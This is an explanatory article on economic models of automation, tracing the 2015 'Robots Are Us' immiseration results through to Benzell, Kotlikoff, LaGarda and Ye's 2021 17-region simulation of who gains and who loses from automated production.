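# "Simulating Endogenous Global Automation": Benzell, Kotlikoff, LaGarda and Ye's model of the world economy

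## 2015: "Robots Are Us" and how automation could make later generations poorer

*Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* is a working paper by the economists Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Victor Yifan Ye. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, released it in September 2021. It describes a computer model of the world economy, divided into 17 regions, in which firms choose when to adopt more automated ways of producing.

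Part of the thinking behind the global model goes back to a much smaller model in *Robots Are Us*, a paper that Benzell, Kotlikoff and LaGarda published in February 2015 with Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia University. They asked whether machines that replace workers could end up shrinking the economy that builds them. In their model, a technical advance can raise output for a while and then leave later generations worse off than if it had never come. Economists call that outcome immiseration.

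### Why the savings of the young matter

*Robots Are Us* uses an overlapping generations model, in which people of different ages are alive at the same time. Life in this model has only two stages, each lasting roughly 30 years. Everyone works full time and saves when young, then lives off those savings when old.

An economy's output goes partly to workers as pay and partly to the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings. The owners' fraction is called the capital share, and the workers' fraction is the labour share. Retired people spend what they own, so the next generation's capital has to come from what today's young save from their pay. A technology that shifts income from wages to owners therefore shifts it from the young, who save, to the retired, who spend, and the capital stock can shrink even though the technology is better.

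"Robots Are Us" solves its model for a general equilibrium, a set of wages, prices, interest rates and decisions that are all consistent with one another. It assumes that people foresee the future correctly. The computer starts with guessed paths for the capital stock and the stock of software, calculates the resulting wages and prices, uses those to calculate people's saving, and repeats until the paths stop changing.

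### Workers, goods and code

The model has two types of worker. High-tech workers are better at analytical tasks, and low-tech workers are better at tasks that involve empathy and other people; the paper's examples include musicians, priests and psychologists. The economy produces services, which require only labour from both types of worker, and goods, which require only capital and software code. High-tech workers can write code or work in services, and they move between the two until both pay the same.

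Code here covers any instructions for getting output from capital, including what a machine-learning system has picked up from its human trainers. Its stock grows according to a simple rule:

A(t) = δ · A(t−1) + z · H(t)

A is the stock of code, H is the number of workers writing it, z is their productivity, and δ is the fraction of old code that is still usable in the next period. When δ is zero, no code lasts into the next period, and coders are like any other workers. If δ rises, for instance with the invention of the silicon chip, today's coders start to compete with the accumulated code of coders who have retired or died.

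A second rule determines next period's capital:

K(t+1) = φ · I(t) − p(t) · δ · A(t)

I is the income of the young, φ is the fraction they save, and p is the price of a unit of lasting code. The last term accounts for a good deal of the damage. People can own lasting code, so the young spend part of their savings on it, and that part does not buy machines.

### A boom that ends in lower wages

In the paper's main example of immiseration, δ jumps from 0 to 0.7 and stays there. The young save 20 percent of their income. The two types of worker are interchangeable in services, so they always earn the same. Every figure below is relative to the economy before the jump.

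At first, all workers gain. Coders can now sell the future use of a program as well as its present use, so coding pays better. High-tech workers leave services to write code, services become scarcer and more expensive, and everyone's pay rises by 16 percent. National income rises by 13 percent. But capital starts to fall immediately, because people put their extra savings, and some of the savings that would have gone into machines, into claims on old code.

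Code then accumulates, and because 70 percent of it survives each period, fewer than half as many coders can maintain a stock that is over 50 percent larger. The other coders return to services, which lowers the price of services. Pay falls, so the young save less and the next generation has less capital. Code is worth less when there is little capital to use with it, so the pay for writing it falls further. After six periods the capital stock is 65 percent smaller. In the long run, pay is 44 percent lower and national income is 28 percent lower. The labour share falls from 75 to 57 percent, and the difference goes to the owners of old code.

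The losses are smaller than these numbers suggest, because Benzell and colleagues measure income and pay in units of goods, and services end up 43 percent cheaper. A worker's long-run pay buys about as many services as before but 44 percent fewer goods. People as a whole consume 28 percent fewer goods but 27 percent more services. Lifetime welfare is a fairer summary because it counts both. Expressed as an equivalent percentage change in consumption, it rises by 14 percent for those who are young when the change arrives and is 17 percent lower for those born in the long run, which is still a large loss given that the change was purely an improvement in technology.

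### When the decline does not happen

The result depends heavily on how much people save. If the young save half their income, the long-run fall in national income shrinks from 28 to 10 percent. If they save 95 percent, national income rises by 52 percent, then falls back to 20 percent above its starting point. Pay ends up 2 percent higher, and most of the lasting gain comes from higher interest on savings. No real workforce saves 95 percent of its pay, so this simulation is useful mainly for showing that long-run income can rise rather than fall if people save enough.

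The kind of advance matters too. If coders become more productive (a higher z in the first equation), everyone gains, because the improvement helps living coders without improving the competing code that dead coders left behind. It also helps if code and capital are easy to substitute for each other, because a shortage of capital then does less harm.

The losses do not always fall on the same people. In a version where services need both types of worker together and the young save 70 percent, high-tech pay first jumps by 43 percent and low-tech pay by 10 percent. In the long run high-tech workers earn 14 percent less than at the start and low-tech workers 17 percent more, because so many former coders have moved into services, where they make low-tech workers more productive. National income still ends 17 percent lower. If people also develop a stronger taste for goods just as code starts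 to last, national income falls by 48 percent. This shift in demand towards things that have become easier to make deepens the fall because it draws more workers into coding, which enlarges the later glut, and because it leaves fewer goods to invest.

### Policies that help and policies that backfire

One tempting remedy is to make all code open source, so that nobody can own it and it can no longer soak up savings. To test this, the authors add a fixed cost of running a firm and give each firm a small endowment of free code. They raise δ only to 0.25 and set saving at 50 percent. As long as code remains private, nobody loses in the long run: high-tech workers earn 14 percent more, and low-tech workers gain as well. Firms enter or leave the market until the free code is just worth the cost of setting up, which stops the value of extra code from collapsing. (The authors note that this protection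 disappears if a few large firms dominate and the number of firms cannot adjust.)

If code instead becomes public property one period after someone writes it, coders have no future rights to sell. The number of firms more than doubles as new firms use the free stock of code, and they hire fewer coders. National income peaks at 5 percent above its starting level and ends 8 percent below it. This rule removes the competition between code and machines for people's savings, but the loss of coders' pay outweighs this benefit. The best outcome occurs when code has an owner who can license it to every firm at once.

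Restricting the supply of labour may raise wages for a time, but it can also reduce total pay, and with it the saving that later wages depend on. In the simplest version of the model, having fewer high-tech workers does not even raise their wage, because others leave services for coding jobs.

Benzell and colleagues recommend taxing the workers who gain from the boom. The government would save the proceeds, which would keep the capital stock from falling, and later use them to pay people a basic stipend as wages decline. They argue for this policy in their conclusion but do not simulate it.

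### The 2012 forerunner and the companion paper

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) had already described the chain from wages to saving to capital, in an economy where each newborn generation may be worse off than the one before. In that model, smart machines replace young, unskilled workers and make older, skilled workers more productive. The young then earn too little to invest in machines or in their own training, and pass on an economy with less of both.

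A companion paper from April 2015, *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), simplifies the argument further by leaving out code. Savers can invest in robots, which produce without labour, or in ordinary machines, which need workers to run them. They choose whichever earns the higher return, so when robots improve, they move money out of ordinary machines until the two returns are equal again. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wage falls.

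This model is simple enough to yield an exact condition. Write ε for the capital share in firms that use workers. With a single good, better robots harm all later generations when

ε / (1 − ε) > the fraction of income that the young save.

With a capital share of one third, the left side is one half, so the harm occurs whenever the young save less than half their pay. Suppose they save 30 percent and robots become twice as productive. Wages are then 29 percent lower, while each dollar saved pays back twice as much in old age. On balance, each later generation is about 13 percent worse off. The only generation to gain is the one that earned its wages just before the improvement and retired just after it.

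Sachs and colleagues also show that a government can turn this loss into a gain for every generation by taxing the capital income of the old and giving the young just enough to make up for the fall in wages. The young then save as much as before, and the old are still better off after the tax because the robots are more productive. In one of their simulations, the necessary tax is about 70 percent of capital income.

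"Robots Are Us" also considers an economy with a second good that robots cannot make, such as personal services. Small improvements in robots still lower welfare, for the same reason as before. But once robots are productive enough to take over the first good entirely, retirees can grow richer and want more of the human-made good. Its price rises, wages rise with it, and the young save more, which pays for more robots. Past a threshold, this cycle sustains itself and the economy grows without limit. The paper describes the resulting path of welfare as a "noisy U". The threshold is high with the values in the simulation, so an economy could spend a long time with lower welfare before reaching it. Each unit of capital put into robots has to yield about 7.6 units of goods over a period, whereas the simulation with the 70 percent tax starts at 1.25 and goes up to 2.

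Saving protects people in both 2015 models, but in different ways. In *Robots Are Us*, it raises wages. In the one-good robot model, any additional savings go into robots and the wage stays the same, as Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda (2018) explain in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*. People who save more still benefit because they collect more of the higher return. In a later model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, however, a higher saving rate leads to more automation, which at first lowers wages and then slows their growth. Saving more is therefore less certain to help than *Robots Are Us* alone would suggest.

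### Zeira's argument: machines go where labour is dear

The models so far mostly take the new technology as given and trace its effects. In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), Joseph Zeira, an economist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had already asked who would adopt it. He considered inventions that save labour but require more capital. Such an invention pays only if the wages it saves exceed the cost of the capital it needs. If a machine costs $10,000 a year in interest and upkeep and does the work of one person, a firm will buy it where that person earns $15,000 a year but not where the person earns $5,000.

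Productive countries have high wages, so they adopt the machines, which makes them more productive still. Poorer countries keep the old methods, and the gap widens. In *Machines as Engines of Growth*, Zeira describes the same loop within one economy, where high wages encourage firms to use machines and industrialisation raises wages. Automation is good for workers in this account, at least where it happens. As Benzell and colleagues pointed out in 2021, this is partly because Zeira's 1998 model holds the saving rate constant, which rules out the decline in saving at the centre of the 2015 papers.

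*Robots Are Us* borrows Zeira's idea in one extension, where firms can switch between a production method that relies more on code and one that relies more on capital. With a saving rate of 90 percent, the economy alternates between the two throughout the simulation. People who are young in a code-heavy period earn high wages and then high interest in old age, while those born one period earlier or later get low wages and low interest. The extension models only one economy, so Zeira's point about rich and poor countries does not apply.

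The 2015 work could not establish how large these effects would be in practice. Its parameter values are round numbers chosen for illustration, often one half, and depending on those values, the long-run change in national income in the main examples ranges from a fall of 48 percent to a rise of 20 percent. When Benzell, Kotlikoff and LaGarda later fitted a model to real data with Ye, they found the saving effect relatively unimportant. Both 2015 models also describe a closed economy, where the savings of the local young must finance every machine. In reality, capital can cross borders. A country whose workers save little may still automate with foreign money, and one that does not automate may lose its own capital to countries that do.

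## 2021: how the model of 17 regions works

The 2021 model drops the 2015 papers' assumption of closed borders. Benzell and colleagues sort more than 150 countries, home to 99 percent of the world's population, into 17 regions that produce the same good and share one capital market. Eight regions are single countries, including the US, China and India, and the others are groups such as Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa. The simulation starts in 2017. Every year, the firms in each region choose between the production method they used in 2017 (the legacy technology) and the most automated method available to them that year (the frontier technology).

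### People, governments and borders

The 2021 model replaces the two stages of life in the 2015 papers with 101 age groups, from newborns to 100-year-olds. Adults start work between 18 and 21 and stop at a retirement age that varies by region. Each year they decide how much to work, spend and save, and they correctly foresee future wages, taxes and returns. Nobody can buy an annuity, which would turn savings into a guaranteed income for life, so many people die with money left over. That money goes to their spouse or adult children.

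Everyone belongs to a high-, middle- or low-skilled group for life, and children inherit their parents' group. Benzell and colleagues based the groups on income rather than schooling, and set their sizes so that each group earned a third of its region's labour income in 2017. In the US, the high-skilled are the top 4 percent of earners, the middle-skilled are the next 20 percent and the low-skilled are the remaining 76 percent.

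Governments pay for pensions, health care, education and other services with taxes on income, consumption, payrolls and company profits. They keep debt constant relative to GDP, so they have to raise income and consumption taxes when spending outgrows revenue. In an ageing region, pensions push up the tax on work, which gives firms another reason to automate.

Goods and capital cross borders freely, but migration follows United Nations projections and does not respond to wages. Capital moves until it earns the same return everywhere after corporate tax. The papers call this common return the world rate of return or the interest rate.

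### What sets wages and returns

In each region, output Q comes from capital and three kinds of labour:

Q = T · (eK · K)^α · (e1 · l1)^β1 · (e2 · l2)^β2 · (e3 · l3)^β3

K is the capital stock, and l1, l2 and l3 are the amounts of low-, middle- and high-skilled labour. T is total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much a region produces from given amounts of capital and labour. The e terms convert each input into an "effective" amount and are the same in every region. The exponents add up to one. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which each exponent is the fraction of output that goes to that input, so α is the capital share.

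Competing firms pay each input what one more unit of it adds to output:

w(k) = β(k) · Q / l(k)

r = (1 − τ) · (α · Q / K − d)

Here w(k) is the wage of skill group k, r is the world rate of return, τ is the region's tax rate on capital, and d is the fraction of capital that wears out each year.

### Automation as a change of exponents

In this model, adopting the frontier technology changes only the exponents, not T or the e terms. Economists usually represent better technology as a higher T. In the baseline scenario, capital's exponent in the US can rise from 0.341 in 2017 to 0.369 in 2050, and high-skilled labour's from 0.220 to 0.264. Middle-skilled labour's falls from 0.220 to 0.205, and low-skilled labour's from 0.220 to 0.161. The frontier does not change after 2050.

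The wage equation implies that these changes would raise high-skilled wages by 20 percent and cut low-skilled wages by 27 percent if output and hours stayed the same. US output would have to grow by 37 percent to restore low-skilled wages. The second equation implies that firms would want 8 percent more capital per unit of output if the return on capital stayed the same. In an open economy, some of that capital can come from abroad.

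Benzell and colleagues describe this frontier as moving at the pace of US income shares between 1980 and 2017, but their baseline is somewhat slower. They put the fall in the US labour share over those 37 years at 4.3 percentage points, which is equivalent to 3.8 points over the 33 years to 2050. The baseline scenario instead lowers the labour share by 4.25 percent, or 2.8 points.

Other regions' frontiers move at the same percentage pace from their own starting points:

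| Region | TFP in 2017 (US = 1) | Capital share, 2017 | Frontier capital share, 2050 | High-skilled share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 1.00 | 0.341 | 0.369 | 4.0% |
| Western Europe | 0.69 | 0.368 | 0.395 | 10.9% |
| China | 0.34 | 0.383 | 0.409 | 6.0% |
| India | 0.29 | 0.267 | 0.298 | 3.0% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.18 | 0.281 | 0.311 | 4.8% |

### When the frontier is worth adopting

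Because adoption leaves TFP alone, it can lower output as well as raise it. Firms switch when output with the frontier exponents (marked with a star) would be higher than output with the old ones:

Q\*/Q = (eK · K)^(α\*−α) · L1^(β1\*−β1) · L2^(β2\*−β2) · L3^(β3\*−β3) > 1

Each L is an amount of effective labour, e · l. The comparison uses the same capital and labour on both sides, whereas *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) lets these inputs adjust before comparing.

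Suppose that only capital's exponent rises and the three labour exponents fall equally. The logarithm of output then changes, per unit of α, by

ln(eK · K) − (ln L1 + ln L2 + ln L3) / 3

This is positive when

eK · K > (L1 · L2 · L3)^(1/3)

In words, effective capital has to exceed the geometric mean of the three kinds of effective labour. If these are 2, 4 and 8, for example, the threshold is 4. The 2021 paper prints the condition without the exponent of one third, which would make the threshold 64. This must be a mistake, since the line of logarithms just above it divides by three.

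To show which regions pass this test, Benzell and colleagues simplify to one kind of labour and a region too small to influence the world return. Ignoring taxes and wear, firms there add capital until the yield of the last unit, α · Q / K, equals r. Replacing Q with the production function and rearranging gives

eK · K / (e · l) = (α · T · eK / r)^(1/(1−α))

The region adopts if this ratio is above one, which is the case whenever α · T · eK is greater than r.

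In an example with invented numbers, capital's share is 1/3 and the return is 5 percent. In a region where T · eK is 0.20, the ratio is 1.54, and firms adopt the frontier technology. Where T · eK is 0.12, the ratio is 0.72, and they keep the legacy technology. If the frontier technology raises capital's share by three percentage points, the first region gets 1.3 percent more output from the same inputs, while the second would get 1.0 percent less. Adoption becomes profitable in the second region only once the return falls below 4 percent.

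Zeira's argument about expensive labour and cheap machines applies here too, with TFP as the underlying cause. Productive regions attract more capital per worker, so a capital-intensive technology suits them better. The rule also links the regions to one another. Abundant savings lower the world return on capital and bring more regions to the threshold, but each region that adopts needs more capital, which raises the return again.

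A higher initial capital share also favors adoption. The second region in the example would adopt immediately if its share were above 0.42. A larger share deepens the loss only for regions far below the threshold, because the share also appears inside the brackets. The 2021 paper describes this effect as applying to regions below the threshold in general.

Firms have no reason to pick a technology between the old one and the frontier. With given inputs, the logarithm of output is linear in the exponents, so one of those two technologies is always best. A region that adopts the frontier technology can go back to its 2017 method in any later year.

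### The French estimate and the skill shift

The e terms determine how close each region is to the threshold. They cannot be estimated from ordinary data on output and inputs alone, because the effect of raising capital's exponent depends on whether K is measured in dollars or thousands of dollars. Benzell and colleagues therefore use an estimate from French manufacturing that one more percentage point of capital share goes with 0.3 percent more output from the same inputs. For the US in 2017, this puts effective capital 35 percent above the geometric mean of effective labour. Benzell and colleagues use the resulting e terms for every region and year.

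The model relies heavily on this one estimate. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, compared 598 French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 with almost 55,000 that did not. The buyers' labour share fell by 4.3 points relative to the other firms, and their TFP rose by 2.4 percent, or about 0.56 percent per point. With the further controls added as a check in the *Online Appendix for "Competing with Robots"*, the labour share fell by 3.5 points and TFP rose by 1.2 percent, or about 0.34 percent per point, which is close to the figure in the model. But when Acemoglu and colleagues gave larger employers more weight, TFP fell by 1.1 percent, with a margin of error that includes zero. They also caution that firms with better prospects may be the ones that buy robots. These results are weak evidence of how India's whole economy would respond over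 several decades, and the 2021 paper gives no specific reason for applying the estimate worldwide.

Benzell and colleagues know of no estimates for shifts between skill groups. They assume that moving a percentage point of income share from low-skilled to middle- or high-skilled labour leaves US output practically unchanged. They argue that replacing low-skilled tasks with higher-skilled ones should not reduce output, and they regard the result as a lower bound on the impact of automation.

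However, the assumption holds only for the US mix of workers. The ratio of high-skilled to low-skilled workers in Western Europe is more than three times the US ratio. With the same e terms, a one-point shift from low- to high-skilled labour adds roughly 1.2 percent to output in Western Europe. In Brazil, where only 2 percent of people count as high-skilled, it subtracts about 0.7 percent. These are rough calculations from the group sizes and ignore differences in hours. For some regions, then, the skill shift may matter more than the capital shift. The simulations support this, since Western Europe adopts immediately in the baseline but waits if the frontier raises only capital's share. Because the group sizes come from income data, a region with more equal pay appears more skilled in the model, and readier to automate.

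Appendix C of the 2021 paper tests the skill assumption by supposing that a one-point shift towards middle- or high-skilled labour adds 0.3 percent to US output. China, which adopts in 2027 in the baseline, then adopts immediately. Two other late adopters, former Soviet Central Asia and a region centred on Southeast Asia, adopt about 20 years earlier. South Africa, which never adopts in the baseline, adopts in 2059, returns to its legacy technology in 2074 and adopts permanently in 2102. The other regions that never adopt in the baseline still do not.

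The test changes the broad pattern of results less than it changes the adoption dates. US output in 2050 is 6.5 percent above the no-automation scenario, in which every region keeps its 2017 technology, instead of 5.2 percent. The world return that year is 3.4 percent instead of 3.3 percent. Low-skilled Americans born in 2000 lose 9.8 percent of their lifetime welfare relative to no automation, compared with 11 percent before, although welfare figures from the two versions are not strictly comparable. The test does not change the French estimate itself.

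### Growth paths, fitting and solution

Each region's TFP starts at the level that reproduces its 2017 GDP. It then grows so that, without automation, GDP in 2100 matches the projections in Müller, Stock and Watson's *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (2019). The published version, *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022), uses data on GDP per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. Excluding a common trend of 1 percent a year, China's TFP rises from 34 percent of the 2017 US level to 100 percent by 2100, while Sub-Saharan Africa's stays at 18 percent.

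Because TFP is so important for adoption, these projections largely determine which regions will ever automate. Müller and colleagues stress that growth paths over 100 years are very uncertain, but the model uses a single path for each region, the average of a forecast made jointly for all countries and one made country by country. In *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (2025), Liu and McKibbin surveyed other projections of this kind and found that they tend to agree for advanced economies but vary considerably for developing regions, where adoption is most in doubt.

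The model has 464 parameters, and changing one often disturbs several results at once. For example, higher TFP draws in capital, so GDP rises by more than TFP does. To avoid adjusting parameters by hand, Benzell and colleagues ran the model about 10,000 times with random settings and used a regression method that discards weak influences to find which parameter matters most for each target. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters, some of them jointly, to try to bring every result within 2 percent of its target. The fit is very close for 2017 GDP and looser for 2100, when US GDP without automation is $108.0 trillion against a target of $112.4 trillion. Because the method pairs every target with its own parameter, a close fit is evidence that the algorithm works but only weak evidence that the model can predict.

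The computer solves the model by repeated guessing, as in *Robots Are Us*. It starts with a path for the US capital stock and paths for labour supply in every region. From these it calculates the world return, the capital that firms in the other 16 regions want at that return, and wages. Households then revise their plans for work and saving, and governments reset their taxes. The capital left over for the US is the basis for the next guess. The computer stops when world supply and demand for output differ by less than 0.01 percent in every year. The calculations involve over four million equations and cover up to 500 years, because people alive in 2100 also plan ahead.

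### Objections to the main assumptions

A Cobb-Douglas function sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at one. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of capital, firms use 10 percent more capital per worker and income shares stay the same, so only a new technology can change those shares. If machines could replace workers more easily than this, a long fall in the return on capital would raise capital's share even in regions that keep the legacy technology. Benzell and colleagues do not directly defend the value of one. They defend changing the exponents on the grounds that earlier theories of automation also predict a rising capital share, and Acemoglu and colleagues represent automation the same way in their appendix. A footnote in the 2021 paper mentions a plan to measure how well capital can substitute for different occupations.

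The single good is a bigger simplification. It rules out the human-made services that eventually pulled wages up in one of the 2015 models. It also prevents regions with cheap labour from specialising in labour-intensive products and trading them for machine-made ones. As Benzell and colleagues noted in 2026, free movement of capital does not equalise wages in a model with four inputs and only one product. With more products, trade might bring wages closer together. The 2021 paper partly compensates for having only one good by giving each region its own exponents, which reflect its mix of industries. But that mix can change only through adoption, and a region's whole economy adopts at once.

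The model assumes that people's skills are fixed for life, which probably makes it overstate wage inequality in the long run. When high-skilled pay rises, neither other workers nor their children can train for the better-paid work. Benzell and colleagues state this assumption without defending it. Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues, in *The Macroeconomics of Automation*, built a model in which people choose their occupation and whether to work. But their evidence suggests that moving up is hard, since Americans of the type who once held routine, middle-wage jobs are now more likely to be out of the labour force or in low-paid work.

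The model also assumes that differences in patience between regions fade by 2100, because the authors consider it unlikely that households in China and India will keep saving at today's high rates as they grow richer. A slower change would leave more savings in the world, lower the return and move more regions towards the frontier.

Finally, every region starts with the US distribution of wealth across ages and skill groups, because Benzell and colleagues lack household surveys of similar size for other regions. The effect of this assumption should shrink as the people alive in 2017 die. The model also gives every region the progressivity of US income tax and pensions, and the effect of that assumption does not fade. In the model, high-skilled Americans earn 18 times as much as low-skilled ones but receive only 2.3 times the pension. If China's system redistributes less than the US system,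 automation would hurt its low-skilled workers more than the simulations suggest.

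## 2021: who gains and who loses in the simulations

Benzell and colleagues measure automation's effects by comparing the baseline with the no-automation scenario. A region or worker that "loses" in this comparison may still be much richer than in 2017.

### Ageing, Asian saving and a falling return

Even without automation, the world return on capital falls from 6.0 percent in 2017 to 2.8 percent in 2050 and about 2 percent in 2100. One reason is ageing. Retired people own more than young workers do, so an older world has more wealth per worker. In the US, people over 70 make up 9.0 percent of the population in 2017 and 21.2 percent in 2100. The other is that households in China and India save a lot, and their economies account for a growing share of world output. China owns 17 percent of the world's assets in 2017 and 36 percent in 2050, when a third of its holdings are abroad.

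Americans own 17 percent of the world's assets in 2017 but only 6 percent in 2050. The US still uses 15 percent of the world's capital in 2050, and foreign savers finance the difference. US net foreign liabilities rise from 34 percent of GDP to more than 200 percent.

Cheap capital encourages the adoption of automation and shrinks the capital income that governments can tax, which limits how they can pay for a basic income.

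The population forecasts behind these figures have since changed. Using the United Nations' 2024 projections and the baseline pace of automation, Benzell and colleagues found in 2026 that the return still falls, from 5.9 percent in 2017 to 1.6 percent in 2100. But China's share of world output in 2100 is 14.9 percent, compared with 25.6 percent under the older projections.

### Output rises where firms adopt and falls elsewhere

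In the baseline, the five richest regions adopt the frontier technology as soon as it appears. China follows in 2027 and the region centred on Southeast Asia in 2064. India, the Middle East, Brazil, Mexico and Sub-Saharan Africa are among the regions that never adopt it. The table gives the resulting change in GDP compared with no automation. Japan's group includes South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong.

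| Region | Adoption | GDP in 2050 | GDP in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's group | Immediate | +12.9% | +19.1% |
| Western Europe | Immediate | +12.7% | +16.8% |
| US | Immediate | +5.1% | +8.0% |
| China | 2027 | +3.6% | +11.0% |
| Southeast Asia's group | 2064 | −3.0% | +5.0% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Never | −2.4% | −0.8% |
| India | Never | −2.9% | −0.8% |
| Mexico | Never | −3.6% | −1.1% |
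| World | | +3.4% | +7.6% |

(The introduction to the 2021 paper swaps the 2050 figures for Japan's group and Western Europe, and Appendix C puts the US gain at 5.2 percent.)

Mexico's loss shows how automation elsewhere can harm a region that changes nothing. Firms in the adopting regions want more capital, which raises the world return in 2050 from 2.8 to about 3.2 percent. Investors will keep capital in Mexico only if it earns this higher return, so they withdraw from the least profitable investments there, and Mexico's capital falls by 9.2 percent. Its capital share is 0.365, so with the same labour its output falls to 0.908^0.365, or 0.965, of its previous level. This 3.5 percent fall accounts for almost all of the 3.6 percent fall in the simulation. Each remaining unit of capital in Mexico yields about 6 percent more output, which brings returns there back in line with the rest of the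 world.

The losses shrink after 2050 because the frontier stops moving while savings keep building up. By 2100 the return is only about 0.1 points higher than without automation. Southeast Asia's group moves from a loss to a gain once it adopts automation.

Western Europe gains more than twice as much as the US, and much of the gap probably comes from its larger high-skilled group. The frontier raises Western Europe's high-skilled exponent by 4.3 points, and each point adds roughly 1.2 percent to output, so this change alone adds about 5 percent. The corresponding change in the US adds almost nothing. The size of Western Europe's lead therefore depends heavily on the model's assumption about skill shifts.

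Automation does little to slow the relative decline of the US, because its main competitors automate too. The US share of world output in 2050 is only 0.24 percentage points higher than without automation. If the US alone could use the new technology, its output in 2050 would be 8.3 percent higher instead of 5.1 percent, but its share of the world economy would still fall from 16.4 percent in 2017 to 14.8 percent.

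### Wages and lifetime welfare

In the US, automation affects wages much more than output. In 2050, high-skilled wages are 28.8 percent higher than they would be without automation, and low-skilled wages are 22.9 percent lower. By 2100 the gap is wider, with high-skilled wages 37.5 percent higher and low-skilled wages 21.7 percent lower.

The introduction to the 2021 paper presents almost the same 2050 figures as changes since 2017, which would mean that low-skilled Americans become poorer in absolute terms. The wage equation supports reading them as differences from the 2050 level without automation. The exponent on low-skilled labour falls from 0.220 to 0.161 and output is 5.1 percent higher, so with the same hours the low-skilled wage is 0.161/0.220 × 1.051, or about 0.77, of its level without automation. US output per person almost doubles between 2017 and 2050 in the no-automation scenario,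 so a wage 23 percent below its level in that scenario can still be well above the 2017 wage.

Worldwide, 71.5 percent of adults alive in 2050 have lower lifetime welfare than they would without automation. The high-skilled are the exception, with 92.5 percent better off, but they make up only 5 percent of adults. On average, the low-skilled lose 2.3 percent, the middle-skilled gain 2 percent and the high-skilled gain 10.3 percent.

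People lose 0.9 percent on average, although world output rises 3.4 percent. This average seems to count each person's percentage change equally, since weighting the three group figures by population gives a similar loss of 0.8 percent. A 10 percent gain for a rich person would then offset a 10 percent loss for a poor one, even though the gain is worth far more money, so an average in dollars might well be positive.

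Retired people gain slightly. They no longer earn wages, so automation affects them mainly through the return on their savings, which over the century is only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. Americans born in 1951 gain between 0.3 percent (the low-skilled) and 1.5 percent (the high-skilled). These small gains help explain why 63 percent of adults alive in 2017 are better off, while most of those alive in 2050 are not. Among Americans born in 2020, the high-skilled gain 24.2 percent and the low-skilled lose 12.8 percent.

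Low-skilled workers do better in some of the other adopting regions. In Western Europe, no generation of low-skilled workers loses more than 2.1 percent. The region that includes Japan is the only one where everyone born after 2027 gains, whatever their skill. In a column for the economics website VoxEU, Benzell and Ye attribute this to Japan's many high-skilled workers, very old population and highly redistributive tax and benefit system.

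The last of these must account for much of the gain. By the wage equation, low-skilled pay in Japan's group is still about 17 percent lower in 2050, so pensions, other transfers and lower tax rates have to make up the loss. The model makes taxes and pensions in every region as progressive as those in the US, so any extra redistribution in Japan comes from the size of its programmes, not their design. The 2021 paper does not break the gain down, and its result is a weak basis for expecting low-skilled workers in the real Japan to benefit.

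In regions that never adopt, the exponents stay the same, so wages fall roughly in line with output for all three groups. Slightly higher returns on savings partly offset the loss for people who have wealth.

Most of the inequality in the US comes from the shift between skill groups. Benzell and colleagues also simulated a frontier that raises capital's share by the same amount but reduces the three labour shares equally. In that simulation, US output in 2050 is 6.1 percent higher than without automation, and low-skilled Americans born between 1990 and 2050 gain 0.8 to 4.3 percent instead of losing. But world output rises by only 0.5 percent, partly because Western Europe and Japan's group wait before adopting.

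### What is left of "Robots Are Us"

The 2021 model replaces the 2015 model's single closed economy with 17 connected regions. It also replaces the stock of code with a free choice between two production methods.

Automation still moves income from savers to spenders, but not enough to shrink the economy. The world accumulates more capital with automation than without it. The VoxEU column concludes that the lower growth feared earlier "isn't particularly likely".

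The smaller shock in the 2021 paper may be part of the reason. Labour's share of income drops by 18 percentage points in the 2015 example, but by only 2.8 points over 33 years in the US in the 2021 baseline. Low- and middle-skilled Americans together lose about 7 points of income share, but more than half of that goes to high-skilled workers, who are also saving for retirement, so much less money moves from savers to spenders. The models also differ. In the 2021 model there is no old code to buy, so extra savings go into machines and buildings, and a region that saves too little can borrow from the rest of the world. US output rises even in the 2021 paper's faster scenarios, where labour's share falls much further.

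Benzell and colleagues ended the 2015 paper with three predictions that they considered firm:

- Labour's share of income falls in the long run. It falls in the 2021 model too, but there it is largely an assumption. The exponents of the frontier technology set the new share, and the simulation determines only which regions adopt it and when.
- Technology booms turn into busts. This prediction does not survive. The gain in US output grows from 5.1 percent in 2050 to 8.0 percent in 2100, and high-skilled workers, whose counterparts in 2015 could end up poorer than they began, keep pulling ahead.
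- Output depends more and more on software written in the past. A model without a stock of code cannot test this.

Better technology can still leave later generations worse off, which was the most worrying conclusion of the 2015 model, but the reason is different. Compared with no automation, the average American born in 1950 gains 0.4 percent, while those born in 1980 lose 4 percent on average and those born in 2020 lose 8 percent. In the 2015 model, later generations lost because they inherited too little capital. In the 2021 model they inherit a bigger economy, but the low-skilled, who are three quarters of the population, receive a much smaller fraction of what it produces.

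### Forcing Indian firms to automate

If adopters gain and the others lose, a government might order its firms to adopt, a policy Benzell and colleagues compare to the Soviet Union's forced industrialisation. They simulated such a mandate in the regions that never automate by choice. It raised output only in India, where the frontier technology is close to being profitable.

With a mandate from 2067, India's GDP is 0.8 percentage points higher in 2100 than in the baseline, and 1.5 points higher in 2120. Indian firms reject the frontier technology because they would produce less with it from the same labour and capital. GDP can still rise under the mandate because the mandate changes both.

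The frontier's exponent on low-skilled labour is 0.179, 27 percent smaller than the old 0.244, so the low-skilled wage drops and people work more to recover some of the lost income. Capital's exponent is larger, so capital flows into India, which would otherwise invest part of its savings abroad. The extra work and capital raise output by more than the unsuitable technology lowers it. Low-skilled Indians work up to 4.2 percent more in the years before 2067, presumably because people in the model foresee the lower wages to come. GDP is already 0.4 points higher in 2050.

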